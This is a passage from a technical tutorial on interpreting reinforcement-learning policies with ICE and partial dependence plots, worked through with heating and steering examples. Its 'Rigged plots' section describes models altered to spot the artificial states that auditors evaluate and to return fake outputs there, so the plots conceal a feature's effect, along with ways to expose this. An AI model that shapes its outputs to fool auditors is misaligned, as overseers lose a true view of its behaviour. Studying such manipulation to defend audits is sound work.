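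Similar reversals appear in models of real data. One of the paper's examples uses 156 patients from a depression trial who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model predicts a patient's depression score after 15 weeks, and the plot varies the treatment. The partial dependence curve is flat because switching treatment makes no difference to the average prediction. For individual patients, however, switching changes the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, and the range from −3 to +3 covers almost 20 percent of the observed scores. Colouring the ICE curves by marital status shows that the model generally predicts better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

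Herbinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The hour of the day affects its predictions differently on working days than on other days, but the average curve doesn't show this difference.

All of these examples are supervised models. Opposite slopes cancel in an average whatever kind of model produced them, so a partial dependence curve can hide them in a policy too. This conclusion rests on mathematics rather than experiment, and we can't tell from these examples how often trained policies contain such reversals.

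### A visual test for additivity

Curves that are not parallel prove that the fitted model contains an interaction. They don't prove that the interaction exists in the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between ICE curves can also come from noise, overfitting or limited data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* offers a test for this, modelled on a police line-up:

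1. Fit a model to the data that is additive in the feature of interest and the rest, and record its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors, or their signs, and add them back to the additive predictions. This makes an artificial dataset with realistic noise but no interaction.
3. Train the original type of model on the artificial data and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and place the real plot at random among them.
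5. Ask a viewer to pick out the plot that looks different.

If the real data contain no interaction, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5 percent level. Nobody has to specify in advance what the interaction should look like.

The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial, but the result was weaker for a small neural network that predicted the quality of about 5,000 white wines from their chemistry. The ICE curves for acidity (pH) had suggested that the predicted score generally rises with pH for wines high in alcohol and falls for many wines low in alcohol. The real plot was among the most extreme in the line-up, but a viewer could easily have confused it with an artificial one. So even a neural network trained on data in which pH had no interactions produced curves that were far from parallel.

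This is relevant to policies because many of them are neural networks, but the test doesn't transfer directly. It calculates errors from a table of true outcomes, which a policy doesn't have. The test also isn't needed for predicting what the installed controller will do, because the controller will act on an interaction in the policy whether or not the interaction serves any purpose. The closest substitute for testing whether the task requires the interaction is probably to train the policy several times from different random starting weights and see whether the same bundles of curves return. If they do, that is evidence that the interaction is a stable result of training, though it isn't a significance test.

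### What the average does well

A partial dependence curve is one line, so an analyst can put the curves of several policies on the same axes, or examine twenty features on one page. ICE plots take much more space and attention. If the ICE curves are parallel, averaging them loses no information about their shape.

The average is also the right answer to some questions. An electricity supplier with 1,000 rooms under the on/off policy may want to know how many heaters would run if every room were at 17 °C. With 60 percent of the rooms occupied, the partial dependence value is 0.6, so about 600 heaters would run, and the supplier doesn't need to know which ones.

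Averages are also less noisy. A single ICE curve from a neural network may have small bumps specific to its state, and these tend to disappear in the mean. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) derives that, for a fixed model and independently sampled cases, the sampling variance of the partial dependence value at a point is the variance of the ICE curves there divided by the number of cases. For the heater at 17 °C, the ICE values are ones and zeros with a variance of 0.24, so with 200 independent states the standard error is about 0.035. States from the same rollout are similar, so the real error would usually be larger.

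Heiß and colleagues also show that this sampling variance is zero for a centred partial dependence curve if the feature has no interactions in the model. All the centred ICE curves are then identical, so a single state gives the whole shape. With interactions, a stable estimate of the curve requires more states, and its shape is also less representative of any single state.

The same policy evaluations produce both kinds of curve, so there's little reason to choose between them. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends plotting them together to show whether the average represents the individual predictions. To keep the plot readable, his example draws ICE curves only for the cases at the minimum, maximum and each decile of the predictions. For a policy, this would mean choosing states by the size of the action. That could miss a rare group, such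 as the four reversing states in the sample of 200, if their steering angles were ordinary.

ICE curves can reveal that an interaction exists, but they don't identify the features involved or measure its strength (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022, *REPID*). The steering policy has only two features, so the gear must be responsible. If the state had twenty features, the same X-shaped plot would show that the policy has two opposite responses to heading error, but the analyst would still have to find out what separates them. Colouring the lines by gear would show that the gear does, but the analyst would have to think of trying it.

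## Should the plot show the action, its probability, its value or its consequences?

The steering policy's curves showed an angle, and the heater's showed on or off. Many agents have other outputs that an analyst could plot on the vertical axis to answer different questions. In the table, *return* means the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment onwards.

| Vertical axis | Question it answers |
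|---|---|
| Action | What would the agent do? |
| Probability or logit of an action | How strongly does the policy favour that action? |
| Difference between two Q-values | How much better does the agent estimate one action to be? |
| State value | How much future reward does the agent estimate from here? |
| Simulated return | How much reward does the agent collect when someone runs it from here? |

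### Continuous actions

If the action is a number, such as heating power, it is the natural output to plot. Stochastic policies with numeric actions often output a mean and a standard deviation, then sample the action from that normal distribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* explains the mean when the standard deviation is fixed. One of its example questions is how a pendulum's angular velocity influences the expected torque.

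If the spread also depends on the state, the plot of the mean needs a plot of the spread beside it. Suppose a heating policy has a mean power of 50 percent in two states, with a standard deviation of 2 points in one and 20 in the other. The mean is the same in both, but in the second state the power falls below 30 percent about one time in six. The spread doesn't matter if the installed controller always uses the mean.

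Limits on the action flatten the curves, as in the cut-off heating rule, so the analyst has to choose whether to plot the raw output or the delivered power. When it is −5 °C outside, that rule's raw output falls from 130 percent at 15 °C indoors to 106 percent at 17 °C, while the delivered power stays at 100 percent. Delivered power is the right choice for predicting energy use. The raw output shows whether the policy still responds to the temperature and how far its output is from the limit.

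Clipping also shifts the average of a random action. If the action has a mean of 100 percent and a standard deviation of 20, half the draws exceed the limit and the heater cuts them to 100, so the average delivered power is about 92 percent. Near a limit, the analyst should plot the average of the clipped draws instead of the network's mean.

### Two actions and their Q-values

Suppose the heater has only two settings, and the agent has learned these invented Q-values for one state, where *T* is the indoor temperature in °C:

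Q(heat) = 8 − 0.5 × (T − 15)

Q(off) = 4 + 0.5 × (T − 15)

Every column after the first in this table is an ICE curve for the same state.

| T | Q(heat) | Q(off) | Difference | Greedy action | Softmax probability of heating | State value (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 4 | heat | 0.98 | 8 |
| 17 | 7 | 5 | 2 | heat | 0.88 | 7 |
| 18 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 | heat | 0.73 | 6.5 |
| 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | tie | 0.50 | 6 |
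| 21 | 5 | 7 | −2 | off | 0.12 | 7 |
| 23 | 4 | 8 | −4 | off | 0.02 | 8 |

A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the higher Q-value, so it heats below 19 °C and turns the heating off above that. Its action curve is a single step, like the on/off heater's thresholds. The step doesn't show how close the decision was. The Q-value for heating is higher by 4 points at 15 °C but by only 0.2 at 18.8 °C.

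Other agents choose at random and favour actions with higher Q-values. A common formula for this is the *softmax*, which for two actions is

P(heat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q(heat) − Q(off)) / τ))

The parameter τ is usually called the temperature, but it is unrelated to the room's temperature. The probability of heating at 18 °C is 0.98 with τ = 0.25, 0.73 with τ = 1 and 0.56 with τ = 4. The analyst should use the same value as the agent. For a greedy agent, a softmax curve would describe a policy that the agent doesn't follow.

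Now add 10 to both Q-values. Both curves move up, but they still cross at 19 °C, and every softmax probability stays the same because the formula contains only the difference. The added amount can even depend on the temperature. Adding 2 × (T − 15) to both gives

Q(heat) = 8 + 1.5 × (T − 15)

Q(off) = 4 + 2.5 × (T − 15)

Both curves now rise. An analyst who plotted only Q(heat) might conclude that the agent prefers to heat warm rooms, although it still switches the heating off at 19 °C. It's better to plot the difference between the two Q-values, which is 19 − T in both versions. With more than two actions, the analyst can subtract the highest Q-value among the alternatives. The result is positive wherever a greedy agent would choose the plotted action. Averages of raw Q-values, such as those Explainable-RL's package computes, still contain the part that all actions share.

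That shared part can be far larger than the differences. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. On a plot 15 cm tall with an axis from 0 to 15, the two actions' curves would be 0.4 mm apart. According to the paper, when gaps are this small, slight noise in the training updates can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. If a difference curve stays close to zero, the position of the step in the action curve may depend on when training stopped.

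The paper's "dueling" network computes a baseline shared by all actions and a residual for each action, then adds them. According to *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026), the baseline in the Deep Q-Network version is the mean of the state's Q-values. In the original heating example, the mean is 6 at every temperature, and the residual for heating is half the difference between the two actions' Q-values. An analyst can plot a similar residual curve for any network that outputs Q-values by subtracting their mean from the Q-value of the chosen action.

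### The state value

The *state value* is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from a state. For the greedy heating agent, it is the higher of the two Q-values. Some methods train a separate network to estimate the state value, so the analyst may be able to plot it for an agent without Q-values.

A state-value curve can help find situations where the agent's expected return is low, but it's a poor guide to which action the agent takes. In the table, the state value is 7 at both 17 and 21 °C, but the agent heats at only one of these temperatures.

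The curve can also be flat for a feature that is essential to the decision. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives the example of an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero in every state, and no square influences the predicted return. But in the position the paper analyses, the agent loses unless it blocks the opponent's line. A plot of the state value would be flat for every square, including the two that make the block necessary.

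### Probabilities and logits

For a classifier, an analyst can plot either the predicted class or the probability of one class, as *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* explains. A stochastic policy with discrete actions offers the same choice, and the probability is usually more informative because the most likely action hides gradual changes. The probability *p* also has an alternative scale, the *logit*:

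logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, and it has no upper or lower limit. In the heating example with τ = 1, the logit of heating is 19 − T, a straight line. Suppose that expensive electricity lowers it by 3 at every temperature:

| T | Logit, cheap | Logit, expensive | Probability, cheap | Probability, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 17 | 2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
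| 19 | 0 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 21 | −2 | −5 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The two logit curves are parallel, but the probability curves aren't. Between 15 and 17 °C, the probability of heating falls by 10 percentage points when electricity is cheap and by 46 when it is expensive. This happens because the slope of the probability curve equals the slope of the logit curve multiplied by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of heating. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98.

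So temperature and price interact in the probability of heating but not in its logit. Whether two features interact always depends on which output is plotted. Someone who wants to know how often the heater will run should plot probabilities, but to find interactions that the network has learned, they should check the logits first, because converting logits to probabilities bends every curve near 0 and 1.

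However, logits can make trivial changes look large. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the logit by 2.3, more than the 2-point difference between 17 and 19 °C in the table, but barely affects what the agent does.

Programmers also use "logits" for the raw scores, one per action, that a network outputs before the softmax. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so a single raw score is as hard to interpret as a single Q-value. The analyst should plot the difference between two scores or calculate the logit from the final probability.

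### What a curve shows about cause and effect

Someone who sees a falling ICE curve may say that a warm room causes the agent to heat less. This could mean that the temperature reading changes the network's output, that the room's temperature affects the heating over the following hours, or that it changes the agent's reward.

An ICE plot directly tests how one input affects the network's output. Only that input changes, so any change in a deterministic output must come from it. The test requires no assumptions about buildings or weather.

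Claims about behaviour over time and reward also depend on the environment. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out what such claims need. They start from the observation that the partial dependence formula is identical to the back-door adjustment, a formula that estimates the effect of an intervention from observational data. A causal reading requires a model that predicts well, so that it is close to the real process, and enough domain knowledge to check two conditions:

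1. None of the features held fixed is a causal descendant of the varied feature, meaning something that it affects.
2. The fixed features block every "back-door path" between the varied feature and the outcome. Roughly, they account for all common causes of the two.

Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy for the agent's immediate action. The policy is the process that produces the action, so the model is exact, and if the policy has no memory, its inputs are the only systematic causes of the action. But the first condition can fail. Warm weather also warms the room, whereas an ICE curve for outdoor temperature holds the indoor temperature fixed. Under the heating rule, each extra degree outside directly reduces the power by 2 points. If it also warms the room by 0.3 degrees, the power falls by another 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 points, for a total of 5.6, but the ICE curve shows only the direct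 reduction of 2 points.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that ICE curves show this kind of direct effect. They propose *total dependence plots*, in which a causal model adjusts the other features whenever the analyst changes one. The two plots can disagree even about direction. One of their simulations uses parental income P, school funding and graduates' salaries, in arbitrary units:

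funding = 2 × P³ + noise

salary = funding − P² + noise

Raising parental income P from 0 to 1 lowers the average salary by 1 if funding stays fixed, but raises it by 1 if funding responds. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest to predict salary, and its predictions rose with parental income when funding was held fixed, even though the true direct effect is negative. Errors like this are why Zhao and Hastie require the model to be close to the real process before anyone uses its curves to describe the world.

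Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in Boston house-price data. Houses farther from employment centres cost more on average, but the ICE curves fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. They suggest that people pay more for proximity when other attributes are equal, and that the overall trend may come from factors such as higher crime in urban districts.

An agent's actions affect the states it later responds to. At 20 °C the greedy heating agent stays off, but the room then cools, and an hour later the agent may be heating. An ICE curve therefore can't show whether a warmer room at noon reduces heating over the whole afternoon.

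A feature can also change the action without changing the return. In an example from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, a self-driving car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right. The left-hand route to the destination is just as long, so the sign determines the turn but not the distance travelled. Conversely, if a heating controller ignores the electricity price, its action curve for price is flat, but higher prices still reduce its reward.

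A curve of Q-values shows the agent's estimate of the effect on reward, and that estimate can be wrong. Hidden common causes can also make the curve misleading. The office controller has no reading of the heat in the walls, but in its experience warm air usually came with warm walls, because earlier heating had warmed both. Its Q-values at 23 °C may therefore include the benefit of warm walls. If someone warmed only the air with a fan heater, the room would cool faster and the return would probably be lower than the curve shows.

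Zhao and Hastie recommend treating such plots as a source of causal hypotheses, not as a substitute for a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. An analyst with a simulator can often run the experiment.

### Simulated-return curves

To measure how a feature affects the return, the analyst changes it in the simulated environment and lets the agent continue from there:

1. Restore a sampled state in the simulator, including quantities that the agent doesn't observe.
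2. Set the feature to one value from the grid.
3. Run the policy onwards and add up the discounted rewards.
4. Repeat from the same edited state with different random events, say 100 times.
5. Plot the mean return with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of runs.
6. Do the same for the other grid values and states.

If the Q-values in the heating example were accurate, the greedy agent's simulated return would match its state value, falling from 8 to 6 and rising back to 8. A mean return of 5 with a standard error of 0.5 at 23 °C would show that the estimate of 8 was too high.

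The analyst could instead change only the first temperature reading that the agent receives, not the room's actual temperature. With the room at 18 °C, the agent heats if the reading is below 19 °C and gets a return of 6.5. If the reading is higher, it switches the heating off and gets 5.5. The curve therefore drops by one point at 19 °C, which is the return the agent loses from a single bad reading. Changing the actual room temperature would show how well the agent does from a warmer or colder start.

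Random variation can hide a step that small. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two independent means has a standard error of about 0.7. Halving these errors takes four times as many runs. Using the same weather and random numbers at every grid value usually needs fewer runs, because much of the variation cancels when the analyst compares the results.

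The number of simulator steps is the product of the states, grid values, runs and steps per run. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards keep more than 1 percent of their weight for about 460 steps, so each run of the office controller should cover about five simulated days, or 480 steps. With 200 states, 50 temperatures and 100 runs, the plot takes 480 million steps, compared with 10,000 policy evaluations for the ordinary ICE plot. A simulator that performs 1,000 steps a second would need more than five days to compute it. Using 20 states and 9 temperatures reduces the computing time to about two and a half hours. Twenty curves with error bars are also easier to read than 200.

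Another option is to train a model to predict the returns. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for agents that control video streaming and internet traffic, though it doesn't include ICE plots. Its predictor had lower errors on held-out data than estimates from simulated runs. It also took under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250.

Patel and colleagues also split the return by reward component. In one example, a video-streaming agent chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a very similar history. LIME highlighted the same features in both states, but the predicted returns showed that high quality risked stalling the video only in the first. For the office controller, separate curves for electricity cost and discomfort would show which of them makes the return fall.

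Simulation is harder when the future depends on outside events. In Patel and colleagues' applications, the next state depends on network conditions, which training simulators replay from logs. For a live video stream, nobody knows the future conditions, so the analyst has to use a log from another session. Patel and colleagues did this, and their estimates were more accurate when they chose logs that resembled the current state, but the trained predictor was still more accurate.

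Some states can't be set. A real office can't jump from 19 to 23 °C, and many simulators can restart only from their standard starting states. Even if a simulator accepts any room temperature, the analyst also has to choose the temperature of the walls. Cold walls simulate a sudden burst of warm air, while warm walls simulate a room that has been warm for hours, and the returns may differ considerably.

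Other features are tied together by definition. Loftus and colleagues give the example of population, GDP and GDP per capita, where one cannot change while the other two stay fixed. A controller that receives the indoor temperature, the target temperature and the gap between them has the same problem. The network will accept three inconsistent numbers, so an ordinary ICE curve can still be drawn, but no simulator can put a room into that state.

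## When does an ICE curve describe states the agent never reaches?

An ICE curve can describe states the agent has never reached, even when the edited values don't contradict each other. Suppose an agent swings a cart back and forth along a track. The cart moves fastest at the centre and stops for a moment at each end. If an analyst takes a state from one end and changes only the position to the centre, the result is a motionless cart at the centre, which never occurs in a normal swing. Changing one reading in a stack of recent readings has a similar effect, as does changing a building's total power consumption without changing the figure for each floor.

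Evaluating a policy at combinations of feature values the agent never reaches is *extrapolation*. Some of these combinations are physically possible, since someone could hold the cart still at the centre. Others, such as a total that differs from the sum of its parts, can only come from a faulty meter or a programming error. An ICE curve does not show which kind it includes.

A table of correlations may not reveal the problem, because features can depend strongly on each other and still have a linear correlation near zero (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*). The cart, for example, passes each point equally fast in both directions, so its position and velocity have zero correlation over a full swing, although the position determines the speed. Molnar and colleagues recommend scatter plots, or a measure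 that also detects non-linear dependence.

### Why policies are especially prone to this

A policy's own actions create some of the dependence between its features. The office controller turns on the heat whenever the room cools during working hours, so its rollouts contain almost no states with 16 °C at two in the afternoon. A better controller keeps the temperature in a narrower range. If the temperature stays within 0.3 degrees of 21 °C, the agent encounters only three or four of the 50 grid values between 16 and 24 °C in the afternoon.

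Training can also limit which states a policy sees. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that a policy trained only on the states an optimal agent visits is likely to overfit to correlations in those states, such as correlations with the background colour. Training on more of the reachable states makes such overfitting less likely.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) found that Deep Q-Networks made poor decisions in states only slightly different from those they normally visited, even though nobody had chosen the states to fool them. The study tested an early generation of agents on one benchmark task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now.

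### Two successive readings

Consider an invented policy that receives the latest reading of a sensor, *x*, and the previous one, *y*, both between 0 and 1. Its action is

a = x + 10 × (x − y)²

The measured quantity changes so slowly that *x* = *y* in every state the agent visits. The squared term is then zero, and the agent's action equals the reading. The table compares this behaviour with the curves an analyst would get by varying *x* alone, using a sample in which *y* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

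| x | Action in the visited state | ICE curve from x = y = 0 | ICE curve from x = y = 0.5 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 6.38 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 4.33 |

At *x* = *y* = 1 the agent's action is 1, but the ICE curve that starts from zero is 11 at *x* = 1, because *y* is still 0. The partial dependence curve is 4.33 there. It also has the wrong shape, since it is lowest when the reading is near the middle of its range, while the actual action rises steadily from 0 to 1.

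The rollouts contain no evidence about the 10 in the formula. If we replace it with −10, the policy takes the same actions and collects the same rewards in every visited state, but the first ICE curve ends at −9 instead of 11. Two training runs could therefore produce agents that behave identically but have opposite ICE curves. We can check for this by training the policy several times and comparing the curves. If they agree near the visited states but differ elsewhere, the parts far from those states probably come from the random starting weights.

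### What trained models do without data

Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that supervised models behave similarly. They argue against partial dependence plots, ICE plots and importance scores based on shuffled features whenever the model is flexible and its features depend on each other. For example, in a model that includes gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

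In one of their simulations, two features had a correlation of 0.9, but only one affected the outcome. They trained random forests and small neural networks on 200 points at a time, repeating this 100 times. The ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could differ greatly from it elsewhere. A decision tree can only predict averages of outcomes in its training data, so in an empty region it uses the average from one end of the data or the other. This made the irrelevant feature appear to matter. The neural networks' predictions mainly differed from one network to another, and the differences grew with distance from the data. That result is probably more relevant to policies, which are often neural networks.

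Dependence between features is harmless if the model is simple enough. In linear regression, for example, each feature's ICE curves are straight lines whose slope is the fitted coefficient, whatever values the other features take.

Accurate predictions don't rule the problem out. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, used two nearly equal features, much like successive readings, and generated outcomes from the formula

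Y = X1 + X2² + noise

In one simulation study, a neural network was trained on each of 50 datasets. The networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance in cross-validation, where noise limited any model to about 97.2 percent. Yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to show the true effects. By the same reasoning, a high reward shows that a policy works in the states it visits, but it is little evidence about the parts of an ICE curve that cover other states.

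### Detecting extrapolation with dots

The dots that mark each instance's real value on an ICE curve can reveal regions with no data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* simulates 1,000 cases in which X1 and X2 are never both positive, trains a random forest on them, and colours the ICE curves for X1 by the sign of X2. The curves for positive X2 have no dots to the right of zero, but they continue to rise there, roughly in proportion to X1². The forest has extrapolated this pattern from the region where X2 is negative.

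The same check changed the interpretation of the white wine model. As pH increased, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose. No low-alcohol wines had pH values in the range where the prediction rose, so the paper attributes the rise to the trend among high-alcohol wines.

This worked because colouring by one other feature was enough to show the gap. With twenty features, a curve may have plenty of dots around it from states that differ from its own in other ways. A rug plot is even less informative because it shows how often each value of *x* occurs without regard to the other features. In the successive-readings example, the rug would be evenly filled from 0 to 1. The dots would be more informative there because they lie on a straight line from 0 to 1, which is the agent's actual behaviour, and the ICE curves visibly leave that line.

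### Rigged plots

Someone who knows how an auditor makes these plots can exploit the artificial states. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) built models that conceal the effect of a feature such as age. They trained a classifier to recognise unrealistic combinations of features. Their altered model returns the original prediction for realistic inputs and, for unrealistic ones, whatever value brings the average to the desired level.

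Suppose that a vendor who also sells electricity supplies an office controller that heats more when the price is high. The vendor wants the partial dependence curve for price to be flat at 50 percent power. At the highest price, 20 percent of the edited states look realistic, and the controller gives them 90 percent power on average. If it gives the other 80 percent of states 40 percent power, the average is

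0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50

The plot then shows no response to price, while real offices get 90 percent power during price spikes.

Xin and colleagues altered a model of car insurance claims to flatten its curve for driver's age, and a model of reoffending to flatten its curves for age and race. The method didn't require strong correlations. Even in a simulation where each pair of six features had a correlation of only 0.3, the altered model kept about 92 percent of the original predictions on real data. These were all supervised models, but a policy that visits few kinds of state may be easier to alter this way, because artificial states stand out more.

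Plotting all the ICE curves exposed the manipulation in the reoffending model, while the 10th and 90th percentile curves revealed much less. Xin and colleagues caution that a more careful attacker might also make the ICE curves look less suspicious. For a controller, the auditor can also compare the plots with logged actions, since the vendor's manipulation doesn't change how the controller behaves in real states.

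### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should use unrealistic inputs. Changing one feature independently of the others shows how the model uses that feature, which makes the explanation "true to the model". Keeping the features in realistic combinations makes it "true to the data", but a feature the model ignores can then appear to have an effect because it is correlated with one the model uses.

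Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between explanations faithful to the model and explanations faithful to the data depends on the application. They compared the two using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. In a loan model, they replaced each applicant's most influential features with average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the features by the model-faithful ranking, so an applicant who wants to know what to change needs that ranking. The data-faithful ranking was better at finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. It suits a biologist, who uses the model only to find such genes.

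People studying the same controller may need ICE curves over realistic or unrealistic states, depending on their question. An office manager who wants to know how the heating usually responds to a warmer room needs realistic states, and an ICE curve that shows 11 where the agent's action is 1 is misleading. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs unrealistic states. Molnar and colleagues likewise say that extrapolation is a problem when studying a model under realistic data but can be the right choice when studying its sensitivity outside that data.

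A sensor failure can change the policy's input in the same way an ICE curve does. Suppose the reading in the earlier example is steady at 0 and jumps to 1 for one time step. The policy receives *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and its action is 11. One step later, the false reading has become the previous one, so the policy receives *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and its action is 10. One bad reading therefore causes two extreme actions, which no ordinary rollout would have shown.

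Disturbances can also take the agent into states it normally avoids. If someone grabs the cart and holds it at the centre, the policy receives a combination of position and velocity that never occurred in a normal swing. An analyst studying such a disturbance should change every feature it affects. A shove, for instance, changes the cart's velocity before it moves the cart far.

### Restricting the curves

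To study usual behaviour, the analyst can limit each curve to values that are realistic for its state. Hooker and Mentch instead show the whole curve, with a solid line for the realistic part and a broken line for the extrapolated part. They knew the realistic range because they had simulated the data. In practice, the analyst has to estimate which values of one feature occur together with the values of all the others, which is difficult when there are many features.

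The supported part of an ICE curve may also be very short. In the successive-readings example, it is a single point. If the two readings could differ by up to 0.05, it would cover a tenth of the axis.

Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging the shortened curves. If a policy's action always equals the previous reading *y*, whatever the value of *x*, each shortened curve for *x* is flat. But the curves further to the right come from states with a higher *y*, so their average rises with *x* and shows an effect that no individual curve has.

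Fading the curves is less drastic than cutting them. An analyst could train a classifier to separate visited states from artificial ones, as Xin and colleagues did for their attack, and draw each part of a curve more faintly the more artificial it looks. However, the classifier can be wrong, and a faint line can still attract attention if it is the most dramatic part of the plot.

Molnar and colleagues recommend building the grid from quantiles or randomly sampled values rather than equal steps, which can put many points in the gap between ordinary values and outliers. Quantiles and random samples leave few points in rare conditions, as with the electricity price earlier. They can also still produce unrealistic combinations, because a value that is common on its own may not occur with the state's other values.

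### Moving linked features together

Shifting both readings by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a policy with memory, makes the curve for the successive-readings policy a straight line with a slope of 1, which matches the policy's behaviour in visited states. Molnar and colleagues suggest treating groups of features, such as time-lagged ones, jointly, particularly when features are strongly related within groups but not between them.

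Varying linked features together is easiest when the link is exact, as with a total and its parts. Looser links, such as the one between outdoor and indoor temperature, need a causal model, as in a total dependence plot. A joint curve can't show which feature in the group the policy uses. For example, the line with a slope of 1 would look the same for a policy that used only *x*, only *y* or their average.

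### Accumulated local effects

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley introduced, isolate the effect of one feature using only small changes to real states:

1. Divide the range of *x* into intervals, usually with about the same number of states in each.
2. For each state in an interval, run the policy with *x* at the upper end and at the lower end, keep the other features fixed, and subtract the second output from the first.
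3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right to form a curve.

The curve's height is arbitrary, so Apley shifts it to have a mean of zero over the data.

In the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 of the successive-readings example, the difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the state at 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the state at 0.5. If states are spread evenly over the interval, the average difference is 0.1. This equals the interval's width, so the slope is 1, as it is in every other interval. The squared term cancels because the policy only receives readings that are close together.

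ALE also takes little computation, because each state needs only two evaluations. For 200 states, that is 400 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for an ICE plot with 50 grid values. In Apley's 50 simulations with nearly equal features, the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

However, an ALE curve is a single average, so it can hide opposite responses, as partial dependence can. For the steering policy with equal numbers of forward and reverse states at every heading error, the differences cancel in each interval and the ALE curve is flat. An ALE curve also gives little information about large changes. The curve for the two readings rises by 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but making that change in a single state changes the action by between −9 and +11, depending on *y*.

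An accurate ALE curve can still be hard to interpret when features interact strongly. Apley considers a model that multiplies two positively correlated features, each with a mean of zero. Its partial dependence curve is flat, but its ALE curve is U-shaped. The two features usually have the same sign, so increasing the first feature tends to lower the output where that feature is negative and raise the output where it is positive. Apley doesn't consider either curve clearly more meaningful and advises looking at the two features together.

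### Sampling realistic states

The analyst can draw the other features from the states that occur with each value of *x*, instead of keeping them fixed. The simplest version is the *marginal plot*, or M-plot, which shows the policy's mean output over visited states in which *x* is close to each value. Friedman chose partial dependence over this average. For the successive-readings policy, the M-plot is the line from 0 to 1, which correctly describes what the agent does.

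Friedman's objection still applies because an M-plot of the previous reading *y* gives the same line, and would even for a policy that does not use *y*.

More elaborate methods learn to generate realistic values for the features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reports lower importance scores when shuffling is restricted to realistic values than when it is unrestricted. The results depend on how well the generator has learned the relationships between features, and Molnar and colleagues note that these are especially hard to learn with many continuous features.

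An analyst with a simulator can collect some of the missing states by disturbing the agent during its rollouts, for example by holding the cart at the centre for a second. The simulator generates these states, so they are physically possible and the other features have their correct values. But the policy may never have trained on similar states, so its curves there could differ between training runs.

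## How are many curves turned into a stated decision rule?

The on/off heater's rule is easy to state because it is invented: heat below 19 °C if the room is occupied and below 15 °C if it is empty. With a trained policy, an analyst has to recover the rule from the curves by reading a number from each curve, finding out why the numbers differ, and testing the resulting rule on new data.

### Reading a threshold or a slope

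For an on/off policy, the analyst reads off the *threshold*, the temperature at which the curve drops from 1 to 0. The grid only narrows the threshold to a range. If the heater is on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C, the analyst can run the policy at 19 °C, keep the half of the range that contains the switch, and repeat. Seven halvings locate the threshold to within 0.02 °C.

Some curves have no threshold because the output never changes within the grid. It's better to count these separately than to record the end of the grid as their threshold. A curve that switches several times needs several thresholds, and the analyst should check whether the extra switches occur in unrealistic states.

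If the action is continuous, the analyst can fit a straight line to the part of each curve between the limits. Under the heating rule with the cut-off, the slopes are all equal, but the curves leave full power at different temperatures, which are worth recording too.

### Finding the feature that separates the curves

Suppose the analyst has 200 states of the on/off heater, 120 with the room occupied and 80 with it empty. The thresholds have a mean of 17.4 °C, and their variance is

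0.6 × (19 − 17.4)² + 0.4 × (15 − 17.4)² = 3.84

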